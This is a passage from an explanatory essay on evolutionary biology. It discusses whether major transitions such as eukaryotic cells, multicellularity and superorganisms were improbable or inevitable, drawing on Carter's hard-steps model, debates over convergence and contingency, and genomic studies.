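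The most direct test compares ancestors with their descendants and counts changes in each direction. In the reconstruction of cyanobacteria described earlier, losses of multicellularity outnumbered gains. The Scientist's *Multicellular evolution not linear* reports that single-celled cyanobacteria do not resemble one another more than they resemble multicellular ones, as would be expected if the group had evolved steadily from simple to complex. Fu and colleagues also counted more returns to solitary life than origins of eusociality in bees.

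Across life as a whole, by contrast, biologists know of more origins of multicellularity than losses. This difference does not establish a drive toward multicellularity, because multicellular lineages have been rarer and so have had fewer chances to revert. Losses can be few even if each multicellular lineage is fairly likely to revert. Suppose two of 100 single-celled lineages become multicellular, while two of ten multicellular lineages become single-celled again. The counts are equal, but each multicellular lineage was ten times as likely to change.

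Jonathan Marcot and McShea tried to allow for such problems in *Increasing hierarchical complexity throughout the history of life* (2007). Full transitions are too few for a statistical test, so they studied smaller changes in how tightly the members of a group are integrated. They mapped these changes onto published evolutionary trees from many parts of life and found no evidence that increases were more likely than decreases. This study is the closest to a direct test of a drive towards higher-level individuals, and its result favours a passive trend. However, they could have missed a modest upward bias with a sample like theirs, and small changes in integration may not follow the same pattern as full transitions.

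Marine animals have become larger on average, but this is not a trend towards new levels of individual, because a whale and a shrimp are both single animals made of cells. In *Cope's rule in the evolution of marine animals* (2015), Heim, Knope and colleagues compiled the sizes of 17,208 genera from the past 542 million years. The average volume rose 150-fold, more than random change from a small starting size could explain. Most of the rise occurred because groups that were already large split into more genera than the others did.

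The chance of moving up or down may also differ between levels. If ratchets like those in Libby and colleagues' model keep obligate groups from reverting, such groups will accumulate over time even if very few lineages ever become obligate. This trend would not require a general tendency towards larger individuals, and most lineages could remain single-celled throughout.

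## What does a transition that happened only once tell us?

All living animals, plants, fungi and protists descend from complex cells, called eukaryotic cells, that lived about 1.7 billion years ago. Their origin began when a bacterium came to live permanently inside an archaeon. Biologists know of only one such origin, whereas multicellularity arose dozens of times and superorganisms six or seven times. The merger may have been extremely improbable, other mergers may have died out without trace, or the first success may have prevented later ones.

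### How the eukaryotic cell came together

The host was related to the Asgard archaea, the closest known archaeal relatives of eukaryotes. No living species preserves an intermediate stage, so biologists reconstruct the merger from genes. After a gene duplicates, the two copies gradually become different, and the differences indicate how long ago they separated. In *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes* (2025), Kay, Spang and colleagues dated duplications in 135 gene families, 95 from archaea and 40 from bacteria, and inferred the following order of events.

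| Billion years ago | Event |
|---|---|
| 3.05–2.79 | The host's lineage splits from its closest known archaeal relatives |
| 3.0–2.25 | The host evolves an internal skeleton, internal membranes and the beginnings of a nucleus |
| About 2.2 | The ancestor of mitochondria is living inside the host |
| 1.80–1.67 | The last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes |

About 85 percent of the duplications in archaeal genes came before the merger. This contradicts theories in which the mitochondrion came first and supplied the energy for everything else. It also weakens the idea that bacteria stayed simple because they lacked energy, although the host may still have been small.

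Other genetic evidence suggests that the host contributed most. *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis* (Tobiasson, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared eukaryotic genes with those of more than 47,000 bacteria and archaea. In the 4,290 sets of related genes with the clearest ancestry, Asgard archaea had half of the statistical support for being the closest relatives. The mitochondrial ancestor contributed mainly genes for producing energy and for assembling the iron–sulphur clusters that many proteins need. Many other bacteria contributed the rest. *Gene ancestries reveal diverse microbial associations during eukaryogenesis* infers several waves of gene transfer from different bacteria, but transferred genes do not show that their donors lived inside the host.

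Researchers still disagree about the order of events. *Eukaryogenesis*, a 2026 critique of Kay and colleagues, objects that their account requires a cell that ate bacteria to form a partnership with one. The critique favours a merger between cells that already exchanged nutrients. Kay and colleagues could not determine whether the host could swallow other cells before it acquired the mitochondrion.

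On their dates, the host's lineage took about 1.1 billion years to become a modern eukaryotic cell. Even if some part of that process was extremely improbable, that part was not necessarily the merger.

### Other permanent mergers

*Living together* (Karnkowska, García-Cunchillos and Sałek, 2026) counts four independent cases in which a bacterium became an organelle, a specialised compartment of a cell.

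| Organelle | Host | Age | Living descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitochondrion | An archaeon | About 2.2 billion years | All eukaryotes |
| Plastid, which photosynthesises | A single-celled eukaryote | Over 1.5 billion years | 450,000–500,000 species, mostly land plants |
| Photosynthetic organelle of *Paulinella* | An amoeba | 90–140 million years | A few species |
| Nitroplast, which captures nitrogen from the air | A marine alga | About 91 million years | *Braarudosphaera bigelowii* and close relatives |

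The plastid also spread through further mergers, when other single-celled eukaryotes took in algae that already had one. Diatoms and several other large groups acquired their plastids this way.

Biologists recognised the nitroplast as an organelle in 2024, partly because it imports many proteins from the host. The host has only one nitroplast, which divides in step with it. According to *Protein import into bacterial endosymbionts and evolving organelles*, the nitroplast has lost the genes needed for photosynthesis. The host depends less on the nitroplast than the nitroplast depends on it, because the host can lose its nitroplast in the laboratory when researchers supply nitrogen. The merger may therefore be incomplete by West and colleagues' test of mutual dependence.

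Many other partnerships have stopped earlier. Some *Epithemia* diatoms pass nitrogen-capturing bacteria to their offspring, but nobody has shown that these bacteria import host proteins. Other single-celled organisms take plastids from the algae they eat, but have to keep replacing those plastids.

These cases, like other egalitarian transitions, show that unrelated cells have merged permanently more than once. But the hosts of the three later organelles were already eukaryotes, with the internal skeleton and membranes that help a cell take in another, so their success is weak evidence of how readily an archaeon could do the same. Some bacteria house other bacteria, but no such partnership is known to have produced anything like a eukaryote.

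### Carter's hard steps

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter proposed a way to infer from an event's timing that it was improbable. Humans appeared when the Earth was almost five billion years old, about halfway through the Sun's expected life of ten billion years. Carter saw no reason why evolution should take about as long as a star's life. If intelligent life usually evolved much faster than stars age, we would expect to find ourselves near a younger star. If it usually took much longer, most planets would never produce it, and the few that did would probably be late. Carter concluded that intelligent life usually takes much longer to evolve than a star like the Sun lasts.

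The explanation requires at least one hard step, meaning a necessary change that would happen given unlimited time but is unlikely in the time available. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, compares hard steps to throwing two sixes in a row with a die, which is likely in hundreds of throws but unlikely in a dozen.

Suppose *n* hard steps have to happen in a fixed order within time *T*. If step *i* has a rate of *λᵢ*, its average waiting time is 1/*λᵢ*. When this is much longer than *T*, the chance of the step happening within *T* is about *λᵢT*. If the order did not matter, the chance of completing all the steps would be the product of these chances. But there are *n*! possible orders, all about equally likely, and only one is right. The chance of success is therefore

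*P* ≈ (*λ*₁ × *λ*₂ × ... × *λₙ*)*Tⁿ*/*n*!

Suppose a planet stays habitable for 5 billion years, and four evolutionary steps have average waiting times of 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 billion years. The chances of each step happening in that time are about 0.1, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005. The chance that all four happen in the required order is the product of these divided by 4!, or 24, which is about 1 in 100 million.

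On the rare planets where all four steps happen, the expected time before each step is *T*/(*n* + 1), or one billion years. The hardest step is 20 times as hard as the easiest but takes no longer on average, because a very improbable event is almost equally likely at any moment in the window. On these planets, the dates of the steps are like four points placed at random on a line five billion years long. The points divide the line into five pieces with an average length of one billion years, and the last piece is the habitable time left after the final step. Making a step harder reduces the number of planets that complete all four, but hardly changes the timing on those that do.

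Individual gaps can differ greatly from the average. In this example, any one gap has a 13 percent chance of exceeding two billion years and a 15 percent chance of lasting less than 200 million.

Cancer researchers have used the same model since 1953, as Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) point out in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. A human cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous. This is very unlikely in any one cell, but a person has about 30 trillion cells, and about 40 percent of people develop cancer. The risk rises as a power of age, as the model predicts.

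For the history of life, the number of hard steps is much less certain. Carter originally thought the Earth would stay habitable for about another five billion years, which suggested one or two steps. Later climate models reduced this to about one billion, and Carter raised his estimate to between four and eight. Hanson and colleagues made two estimates, both using a habitable window of 5.4 billion years. The 1.1 billion years they expect to remain imply about four steps, but the roughly 0.4 billion years that life took to appear imply twelve or thirteen. The calculation also doesn't show which steps were hard, although Carter and many others include the eukaryotic cell.

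### Why success says little about probability

If observers need complex cells like the eukaryotic cell, all of them will find that such cells evolved among their ancestors. This is true whether these cells evolve on half of all planets with simple life or on only one in a million, as long as there are enough planets for observers to exist somewhere. The evolution of the eukaryotic cell on Earth therefore gives no reason to prefer one of these probabilities to the other.

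The dates of the steps provide some information about how long such steps take on average. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) estimated how well different average waiting times fit the dates, after allowing for the fact that observers only exist where every step finished in time. Very short waiting times fit badly, since a step that takes 100 million years on average would rarely take a billion. As the assumed waiting times get longer, the fit levels off instead of falling to zero, so very long waiting times all fit about equally well.

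In one version of their analysis, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took the steps to be the origins of life, eukaryotes and intelligence. Before using the dates of these steps, they put the probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 1 in 100 chance of completing all three at 27 percent. Using the dates reduced it to 0.2 percent.

That result depends heavily on their starting assumptions, which allowed average waiting times of up to 10¹⁰ billion years. The dates fit an average wait of a trillion years about as well as one of a billion billion, so the assumed range largely determines how rare intelligent life appears. With a maximum of about 40 billion years, the same calculation would give a 10 percent probability that more than one in ten planets like Earth produce intelligent life. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a low maximum unreasonable, but they have no direct measurement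 to support a higher one.

There is also a philosophical objection based on the self-indication assumption, which holds that a person's own existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist. Success would then be evidence for easy steps after all, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that this would overturn their result. They reply that the assumption would also favour almost any bizarre theory with enough observers.

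The observation effect applies only to steps that observers need in order to exist. Nobody's existence depends on *Paulinella* having acquired its organelle, so that merger is ordinary evidence about how often eukaryotes acquire organelles. Counting the mitochondrion as another success would bias the estimate upwards, because nobody could have observed a failure to acquire it.

### Could every step have been easy?

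Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that there were no hard steps. They suggest that each step became likely once the environment allowed it, and that humans arrived late because the Earth took so long to become suitable. They present their account, published in *Science Advances* in February 2025, as a testable alternative to Carter's model and do not claim to have disproved it.

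One possible reason some steps appear to have happened only once is that other lineages also took them but died out. In 2006, the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij found that supposedly unique innovations are more likely than repeated ones to be very ancient, as would be expected if evidence of the other cases had been lost over time. Mills and colleagues count only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, for example. If these had lived and died out over 540 million years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not recognise their fossils as evidence of a separate origin of photosynthetic organelles. Similarly, some early fossils that look like eukaryotes could come from other mergers of archaea and bacteria.

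The ages of the known organelles support this explanation. Two of the three that eukaryotes acquired after their last common ancestor are no more than about 140 million years old. If such mergers happened at a steady rate over 1.7 billion years and all their descendants survived, there would be only about a one-in-fifty chance that at least two of the three would be this recent. Either eukaryotes have recently become more likely to acquire organelles, or many older cases have disappeared.

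Alternatively, the first lineage to succeed may have blocked the rest. Bacteria evolved two ways of using light for energy, one based on chlorophyll and one on a pigment called retinal. The biologists Anthony Burnetti and William Ratcliff argue that both survived because each works better under different conditions, and that together they left little room for a third. Early eukaryotes might have shut out later ones in the same way. But the biologists Austin Booth and Ford Doolittle have called the idea that eukaryotes drove near-eukaryotes to extinction "ecologically naive". *Paulinella* acquired photosynthesis when the world was already full of algae and plants, so established competitors do not always prevent a new merger.

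A successful lineage can also destroy the conditions in which it arose. Life probably began without oxygen, for example, and later added oxygen to the air. This could explain why life has not started again, but the explanation is harder to apply to the eukaryotic cell, because many places without oxygen still exist.

To explain the timing of the steps, Mills and colleagues rely mainly on oxygen.

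| Step | Oxygen needed (percent of today's level) | When the air had enough |
|---|---|---|
| Eukaryotic cell | 0.001–0.4 | By about 2.2 billion years ago |
| Animals | Perhaps 0.1–1 | Disputed, but not before the first lasting rise in oxygen |
| Humans | 53–59 | Reliably from about 400 million years ago |
| Industry based on fire | At least 88 | About the same time as for humans |

Kay and colleagues' date for the mitochondrial merger fits this account well, because oxygen first became a lasting part of the air between 2.43 and 2.22 billion years ago. But the host had begun to evolve its complex features much earlier, and the first mitochondria may not have depended entirely on oxygen. *Comparative analysis of mitochondrial proteomes across the tree of life* reports that, among the ancestral mitochondrion's protein families that came from bacteria or archaea, about 15 percent are typical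 of microbes that live without oxygen.

A lack of oxygen may explain why the merger did not happen earlier, but not why only one lineage from it survives. Oxygen would have become available to many archaea at once. Mills and colleagues acknowledge that removing an environmental barrier usually allows several lineages to evolve the same innovation, so their account holds only if the other lineages died out or were blocked.

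Carter had already reasoned that if oxygen rose because of an improbable evolutionary change, waiting for oxygen was part of waiting for a hard step. Mills and colleagues reply that once photosynthesis had evolved, the first lasting rise in oxygen may have needed only time, between about 100,000 and several hundred million years. They concede that if this rise was itself improbable, it would be a geological hard step.

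Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested the effect of a changing environment by assuming that the last two steps, ending with intelligence, were impossible until oxygen reached modern levels. Faster transition rates then fitted better, but more than 60 percent of the probability remained on rates that gave intelligent life less than a one in a trillion chance. A step that had to wait for a suitable environment took less time to occur once it was possible, but it may still have been unlikely.

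### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson responded in *Life Without Hard Steps?* on the blog Overcoming Bias. He accepts that any given step might have been delayed until the environment was suitable, but argues that this leaves two facts unexplained.

First, the major steps are spaced fairly evenly. Mills and colleagues' own list is the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes, animals and humans. The gaps average about 0.84 billion years, with the shortest at 0.5 to 0.6 and the longest at 1.1 to 1.4. The Earth will probably remain habitable for complex life for about another billion years. Hard steps would produce gaps of similar average length, including the gap between the last step and the end of habitability. Hanson thinks the match would be a remarkable coincidence without hard steps.

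This evidence is weaker than it looks, because researchers chose the steps partly for their even spacing. Hanson and the Earth scientist Andrew Watson both proposed even spacing as a test for candidates, and Carter assigned two steps to each of the longer eons of Earth's history. The gaps are also more regular than the model would usually produce. With five hard steps in 5.5 billion years, all four gaps between them would last at least half a billion years only about one time in ten. Uneven gaps would not rule out hard steps either, since Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022) show in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* that hard steps can happen quickly or in clusters if catastrophes sometimes undo them.

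Humans arrived late regardless of which earlier steps researchers choose. But if the environment were equally likely to become suitable at any time in the 5.5 billion years, humans would arrive in the last billion about 18 percent of the time. That would not be a remarkable coincidence, although it would be more of one if the environment could also plausibly have changed much faster.

Hanson's other fact is that the universe looks empty. He estimates that civilisations whose expansion would be visible from far away arise only about once per million galaxies. If every step up to humans is easy, something else must prevent nearly all planets from producing such a civilisation. It could be a rare starting condition or an obstacle still ahead of us, and Hanson complains that Mills and colleagues do not explore the second possibility. Mills and colleagues point out that searches for alien technology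 have covered very little of the sky. That is a good explanation for why we haven't detected faint radio signals, but a weaker one for why we haven't seen civilisations that would visibly transform whole galaxies.

An empty universe would be evidence that the whole path from lifeless matter to an expanding civilisation is improbable, but it wouldn't show which step makes it so. The improbable step could be the origin of life, and eukaryotic cells could still be likely to evolve once life exists.

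### Evidence that could separate the views

Mills and colleagues propose looking at the atmospheres of planets around other stars. If the origin of life is a hard step, signs of life should be rare on planets like Earth. If life is easy but oxygen-producing photosynthesis is hard, many planets should resemble the early Earth, with life but almost no oxygen. If there are no hard steps, oxygen should be common on older planets. But bacteria alone can add oxygen to an atmosphere, as they did on Earth, so finding oxygen would not show that complex cells had evolved.

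Planets around red dwarfs offer another test of the model. These small stars can last about a trillion years, which is 200 times as long as five billion. With four hard steps, the chance of success would be 200⁴, or 1.6 billion, times as high, provided the steps remain hard over that longer period. Most observers should then live near red dwarfs, unless something makes those planets unsuitable. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore predict that these planets are at least 10,000 times less suitable for complex life than Earth. If astronomers find that they are just as suitable, we will need another explanation for why we orbit the Sun rather than a red dwarf. Hanson and colleagues suggest that expanding civilisations may fill the universe before most life around red dwarfs has time to evolve.

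The clearest evidence of how likely the eukaryotic cell was to evolve would be a second origin. An archaeon with an organelle from a separate merger would rule out the lowest probabilities, because no observer's existence depends on that second merger. Biologists have grown few Asgard archaea in the laboratory, and those resemble ordinary simple cells in size and complexity. Fossils are less likely to provide this evidence, since biologists may not be able to tell which merger a fossil cell came from without its genes.

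Geologists could also test whether the environment caused the delay by establishing what conditions the merger required and when those conditions first existed. If they appeared shortly before the merger, Mills and colleagues' account would become more plausible. If they had already existed for a billion years, the environment could not explain the delay.

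## Do repeated origins show that a transition was inevitable?

Multicellularity arose dozens of times. This shows that the transition was likely given whatever the lineages that made it had in common, and every lineage with a complex body had inherited the eukaryotic cell. It doesn't show that multicellularity was bound to arise, or that something similar will happen wherever independent units compete.

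### Replaying the tape of life

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life like a tape and playing it again. His main example is the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago, when the seas held many strange animals as well as the ancestors of today's. Most of the strange ones died out. Gould argued that a biologist living then could not have predicted which animals would survive from how complex, specialised or common they were. A different set might have survived by luck, and all later animals would then have descended from them. Gould thought humans would probably not appear again in a thousand replays.

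The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris replied in *Life's Solution: Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe* (2003). His argument rests on convergence, the evolution of similar traits in separate lineages. For example, dolphins and the extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs both evolved flippers, and insects and spiders have evolved to look like ants more than 70 times. If evolution repeatedly produces the same traits, a replay should produce them too.

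Powell and Mariscal (2015) point out in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment* that Gould's replay takes complex animals as given. It concerns which kinds of body would survive and leaves open whether cells would form bodies at all. But Gould also claimed that almost every interesting event in the history of life was contingent, meaning it depended on earlier events that could have gone otherwise, and that claim would cover transitions.

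In 2006, the philosopher John Beatty distinguished two meanings of contingency. An outcome may be contingent because the same starting point can lead to different results, or because it depends on a particular past, even if the last stage was predictable. In the settling experiments described earlier, only one of the ten identical *Chlamydomonas* populations formed clusters, which illustrates the first meaning. All ten populations of baker's yeast formed clusters, but that predictable result may have depended on yeast's multicellular ancestry, which would be contingency in the second sense.

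Repeated origins are evidence against the first kind of contingency. They may not be evidence against the second, because lineages with a shared history can all make the same transition if that history made it easy.

### When repetition is evidence

Powell and Mariscal call an outcome radically contingent if it depends on events that would be missing from the vast majority of possible histories of life. A trait can evolve many times in one history and still be radically contingent.

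Suppose each of 1,000 lineages has a 1 percent chance of evolving some trait. The trait will evolve about ten times, and the chance that it never evolves is only about 1 in 23,000. Now suppose the lineages have that chance only because their common ancestor acquired a certain set of genes, which happens in one history out of 100. More than 99 percent of histories will then lack the trait. Biologists in the remaining histories will still count about ten origins, just as they would if the genes were common across histories, so they cannot determine from the count alone which is the case.

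Powell and Mariscal use the term "Gouldian repetition" for cases like the second one, where selection repeatedly acts on inherited machinery that could easily have been different. In an example from Gould, several lineages of crustaceans turned their front walking legs into feeding appendages, each using the same inherited developmental pathway. Treating such cases as independent tests of inevitability is another form of pseudoreplication. Powell and Mariscal make the same objection to a well-known study of *Anolis* lizards, which evolved the same few body types on different Caribbean islands. Although the islands were isolated, the lizards all started with nearly the same body.

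They propose judging each case of convergence by three properties:

- **Independence** is the degree to which the lineages reached the trait without relying on the same inherited machinery.
- **Scope** is how common the necessary conditions are. Looking like an ant is useful only where there are ants, so its 70 origins reveal little about histories without them.
- **Specificity** is how detailed the shared trait is. More histories will contain animals with some kind of insulation than animals with blubber.

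Image-forming eyes do well on all three. They evolved separately in several distantly related groups of animals, light is available on the surface of any planet with a star, and their structure is intricate. Vertebrates and insects share a gene, *Pax-6*, that starts the growth of an eye. Shared genes count against independence only if they explain the feature that evolved repeatedly, and *Pax-6* does not determine whether the eye has one lens or many facets. Powell and Mariscal therefore do not think it undermines the independence of complex eyes.

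A critic could object that most of the roughly 70 lineages with simple eyespots never evolved an eye with a lens. Powell and Mariscal reply that the dispute is over whether a trait would appear at all if evolution were replayed, and a trait that is rare among lineages can still appear in nearly every replay. Similarly, most eukaryotic lineages stayed single-celled, but that does not mean all of them would stay single-celled in a replay.

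### Shared genes in fungi

Complex fungi appear to be a strong case of repetition, with 8 to 11 possible origins of structures such as mushrooms. In *Unmatched Level of Molecular Convergence among Deeply Divergent Complex Multicellular Fungi*, Merényi, Prasanna and colleagues (2020) tested how independent the two largest groups are. One group contains most mushrooms and the other morels, and their lineages separated more than 650 million years ago.

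The researchers compared gene activity at successive stages of growth in the fruiting bodies of nine species. They found 1,026 gene families whose activity changed more than fourfold in most species of one or both groups. Of these families, 560 are older than the fruiting bodies, and 423 of those survive in both groups. Both groups use 314 of the 423, about three-quarters, to build fruiting bodies. The probability of this much overlap arising by chance is less than 1 in 10,000. Only 4 of the 314 families contain genes for meiosis, the cell division behind sex, so the overlap is not explained by both groups using their fruiting bodies for sexual reproduction.

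Merényi and colleagues conclude that the ancestors of these fungi were predisposed to evolve complex bodies. That makes the fungal origins look like Gouldian repetition, but not entirely, because 466 of the 1,026 families exist in only one of the two groups. A change in a gene's activity also does not prove that the gene helps to build the body. To establish that, biologists would have to disable the genes one by one. The comparison covers only two of the 8 to 11 origins.

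Some of the other origins may not be separate. *Neolecta* is a small fungus with fruiting bodies, related to morels but outside their main group. It counts as a third origin on the larger of Merényi and colleagues' two evolutionary trees. But *Innovation and constraint leading to complex multicellularity in the Ascomycota*, a study of its genome, found that *Neolecta* and the morels' group share key developmental genes that yeasts lack. The study concludes that a rudimentary form of complex multicellularity goes far back in their common ancestry, and that *Neolecta* evolved some further functions independently. Either way, a replay that started with the ancestral fungus would probably produce fruiting bodies again. The fungi provide much less evidence about a replay that started earlier.

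### Different genes in animals and plants

More distantly related groups provide a better test. *Molecular and Functional Convergences Associated with Complex Multicellularity in Eukarya* (Benjamim, da Silva and colleagues, 2025) compared the genomes of 81 species, including animals, land plants, fungi, and red and brown algae. It looked for gene segments and gene functions that are more common in species with more cell types.

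The complex groups shared few of the segments linked to the number of cell types. Of these 2,488 segments, 2,422 appeared in animals but in no other complex group. But many functions had expanded in several groups, including cell adhesion, signalling between cells, wound response and immunity, often with unrelated genes. For example, humans have 11 genes in the category for daily rhythms and thale cress, a small plant, has 13, but the two sets have no significant similarity.

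We would expect this if animals and plants evolved complex bodies independently and faced similar problems, but it is weaker evidence about how those bodies first arose. Genes for healing wounds, for instance, may have multiplied only after large, long-lived bodies existed. Biologists also know much less about the genes of algae than about those of animals and land plants, so they may have missed some genes that these groups share.

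Animals and plants inherited many of the same features from their single-celled ancestors. Single-celled eukaryotes have a flexible internal skeleton and internal membranes, and some can produce different cell types at different life stages. *A smartphone analogy to explore the origin of animals* (2026) describes how the single-celled ancestors of animals had already evolved much of the machinery that animal bodies now use, originally for other purposes, just as engineers developed the parts of a smartphone before anyone thought of building one. The lineage leading to fungi gained and lost different genes and produced a different kind of body. So multicellularity seems to have evolved largely independently in animals and plants, apart from what every eukaryote inherits.

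### The Cosmic Zoo

Bains and Schulze-Makuch (2016) make the most confident case for near inevitability in *The Cosmic Zoo*. They argue that once life exists on a planet with enough time and suitable conditions, complex life will very probably follow. If life starts easily, the universe should therefore be full of organisms like animals and plants. They sort major innovations by three models.

| Model | What the innovation requires | Expected pattern |
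|---|---|---|
| Critical Path | One set of conditions that takes time to develop but little luck | Happens whenever the conditions exist, usually by similar mechanisms |
| Random Walk | A very improbable event or series of events | Happens once at most |
| Many Paths | Any one of many combinations of chance events | Happens repeatedly, by different mechanisms |

A Random Walk innovation is much the same as one of Carter's hard steps. Any innovation can also "pull up the ladder", preventing later origins by destroying the conditions that allowed the first.

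Bains and Schulze-Makuch assign obligate multicellularity to the Many Paths model because it appears in distantly related branches of the eukaryotes. Some of their evidence is weak. They include the amoebozoans, whose best-known multicellular members are slime moulds with cells that can live alone. They also cite a family of yeasts with single-celled species, multicellular species and relatives that can switch between the two. But those yeasts probably had a multicellular ancestor, so they show how easily a lineage can return to multicellularity. The case for the model still holds without these examples, because animals, land plants and brown algae are all obligately multicellular.

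The genetic evidence partly fits the classification. Animals and plants often use different genes for the same functions, as the Many Paths model predicts. The two groups of fungi use many of the same genes, which looks more like a Critical Path from a particular ancestor.

For complex bodies, they point out that land plants are more complex than sponges in almost every respect, with specialised tissues for transport, sensing and defence. They also argue that if animals had never existed, plants could eventually have evolved muscles and brains. This is much more speculative, because plant cells have stiff walls that would prevent them from contracting like muscle cells, and no plant has evolved anything close to a brain. That several groups evolved complex bodies shows that such bodies are likely, but not that each group could have become any of the others.

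The largest gap in the argument concerns the eukaryotic cell. Bains and Schulze-Makuch think the crucial change was in gene control. They do not think the cell's structure was hard to evolve, since partnerships in which one cell lives inside another are common and some bacteria have internal compartments. Gene control matters because a specialised cell has to use the genes for its type and keep the rest silent. Eukaryotic genes are off by default, so a new cell type mainly needs a way to switch its genes on. In bacteria, a new cell type would also need ways to silence all the other genes, because bacterial genes are usually on by default.

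They say they do not know whether this "default off" system was a Random Walk or a Many Paths innovation. They still conclude that complex life is very likely wherever life exists, but their evidence supports this only for planets where something like the eukaryotic genome has already evolved. Other biologists disagree about what made eukaryotes special. Bingham and Ratcliff (2024), in *A nonadaptive explanation for macroevolutionary patterns in the evolution of complex multicellularity*, proposed the genetic drift explanation described earlier as an alternative to the idea that eukaryotes had to evolve certain key traits first. Whichever explanation is right, all the known successes happened in eukaryotes.

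Even Bains and Schulze-Makuch agree with Gould on the details. They expect that replaying evolution would produce the same functions with different anatomy, and no humans.

### Traits that evolved once

Counting only repeated traits makes evolution look more predictable than it is. Wong (2019), in *The evolutionary contingency thesis and evolutionary idiosyncrasies*, argues that traits that evolved once should count as evidence for contingency, just as convergence counts against it. One example is the platypus's bill, which detects the electric fields of its prey. Wong gives four reasons why a trait might evolve only once, and more than one may apply:

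- Only one lineage ever met the right environment.
- Natural selection was too weak or inconsistent to produce the trait again.
- Other lineages solved the same problem in a different but equally good way.
- The trait depended on an improbable event, such as a chance migration.

Each is a reason to doubt that a replay would produce the same trait. Wong suggests weighing the two kinds of evidence by asking how probable the observed mixture would be under different degrees of contingency. Suppose that, of ten traits, eight evolved repeatedly and two evolved once. This mixture is 4⁶, or 4,096, times as probable if 20 percent of traits evolve only once as it is if 80 percent do, so it strongly favours the view that evolution is repeatable.

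The result depends on the traits being independent. If all eight repeated traits relied on the same inherited genes, it would be safer to count them as one. The observations would then be one repeated trait and two unique ones, which are four times as probable under the second hypothesis as under the first, so the conclusion would reverse.

Whether a trait evolved once or repeatedly also depends on how biologists describe it. The animal body evolved once, but complex bodies evolved at least five times. The mitochondrion evolved once, but bacteria became organelles at least four times. Some traits may also seem unique only because the other lineages that had them died out. Powell and Mariscal therefore warn against inferring radical contingency from a single origin.

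Contingency could also affect what kinds of individual evolve. In *Contingency and Individuality*, McConwell argues that if chance and history shape evolution as much as Gould thought, biologists should expect many types of individual, with no single property that defines them all. *Individuality, the Major Transitions, and the Evolutionary Contingency Thesis* (McConwell 2017) extends this argument to the transitions themselves, which on this view are of several kinds and need no common explanation.

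The diversity of the known transitions, some fraternal and others egalitarian, does not show that they were contingent. Even if some kind of higher-level individual were certain to evolve, its form could vary from one history to another. McConwell's argument is stronger as an objection to counting all the transitions as repeats of one event. "Becoming part of a larger individual" is a broad description, so it probably applies to something in most histories, but it tells us little about what that would be.

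### What looks likely given eukaryotic cells

If evolution started again from the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes, on a planet like Earth and with the same amount of time, it would probably produce some of the same transitions.

| Outcome | Known origins | What the lineages shared | Likely in the replay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple groups of cells | At least 45 in eukaryotes | Little beyond the eukaryotic cell | Almost certainly |
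| Obligate multicellularity | About ten to several dozen | The eukaryotic cell, and sometimes more | Very likely |
| Complex bodies | Five or six | The eukaryotic cell, and much more within the fungi | Likely |
| New organelles | Three | Eukaryotic hosts and photosynthetic bacteria or their relatives as partners | Likely if such bacteria exist |
| Superorganisms | Six or seven | An insect's body and way of life | Unknown |

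Simple groups may not need eukaryotic cells, since bacteria and archaea form them too. But *A diverse Palaeoproterozoic microbial ecosystem implies early eukaryogenesis* (2025) suggests that complex bodies became possible only after eukaryotes had accumulated the necessary genes and cell structures.

We can roughly estimate how likely complex bodies are to evolve. Five groups have them, but animals should be left out because we are animals and could not have observed a history without them. If complex groups arose independently and at random, averaging 1.4 per replay of evolution, four or more besides animals would appear in only about one replay in 19, so the true average is probably higher. Even with an average of 1.4, three-quarters of replays would produce at least one complex group. This calculation assumes the groups are independent, but they all evolved on one planet with plenty of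 oxygen. A planet where oxygen stayed scarce might produce none.

Other complex groups may also have evolved and died out, besides the five or six that survive. *Prototaxites* was a large organism that lived on land about 400 million years ago. Biologists have often classified it as a fungus, but *Prototaxites fossils are structurally and chemically distinct from extinct and extant Fungi* (2026) found that neither its anatomy nor its chemistry matches any known complex group. If it belonged to a lineage of its own, complex bodies evolved at least one more time than the surviving groups show.

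Superorganisms are harder to judge because every known case is an insect colony. Their repeated origins suggest that a replay of evolution starting with the first winged insects would produce them again. A replay starting with the first eukaryotes would have to produce something like insects first, and insects evolved only once. Shrimp and mole-rat colonies do not show that superorganisms would evolve without insects, because the workers in those colonies are not sterile.

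## What can be predicted from how often transitions happened?

The claim that independent units tend to merge can mean four different things, and the history of life supports some much better than others.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Some group somewhere becomes a higher-level individual | This happened dozens of times |
| A particular population makes the transition | Most never did |
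| The new individuals displace the organisms that did not merge | They came to dominate some habitats, but unmerged organisms survived beside them |
| The new individuals keep merging until only one is left | This never happened |

### Somewhere or here

Somebody will almost certainly win a large lottery, but any given ticket holder almost certainly won't. Transitions can work the same way. Suppose *N* populations each have a chance *p* of making a transition, and what happens in one doesn't affect the others. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one success is

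1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If *p* is 1 percent and *N* is 500, the chance of at least one transition is about 99.3 percent. But any particular population still has a 99 percent chance of staying as it was, and on average 495 of the 500 do. The chance of at least one transition is also about 99.3 percent if *p* is only 0.1 percent but *N* is 5,000.

The rise in the maximum depth of nesting is a trend of this "somewhere" kind, because a single lineage is enough to raise it.

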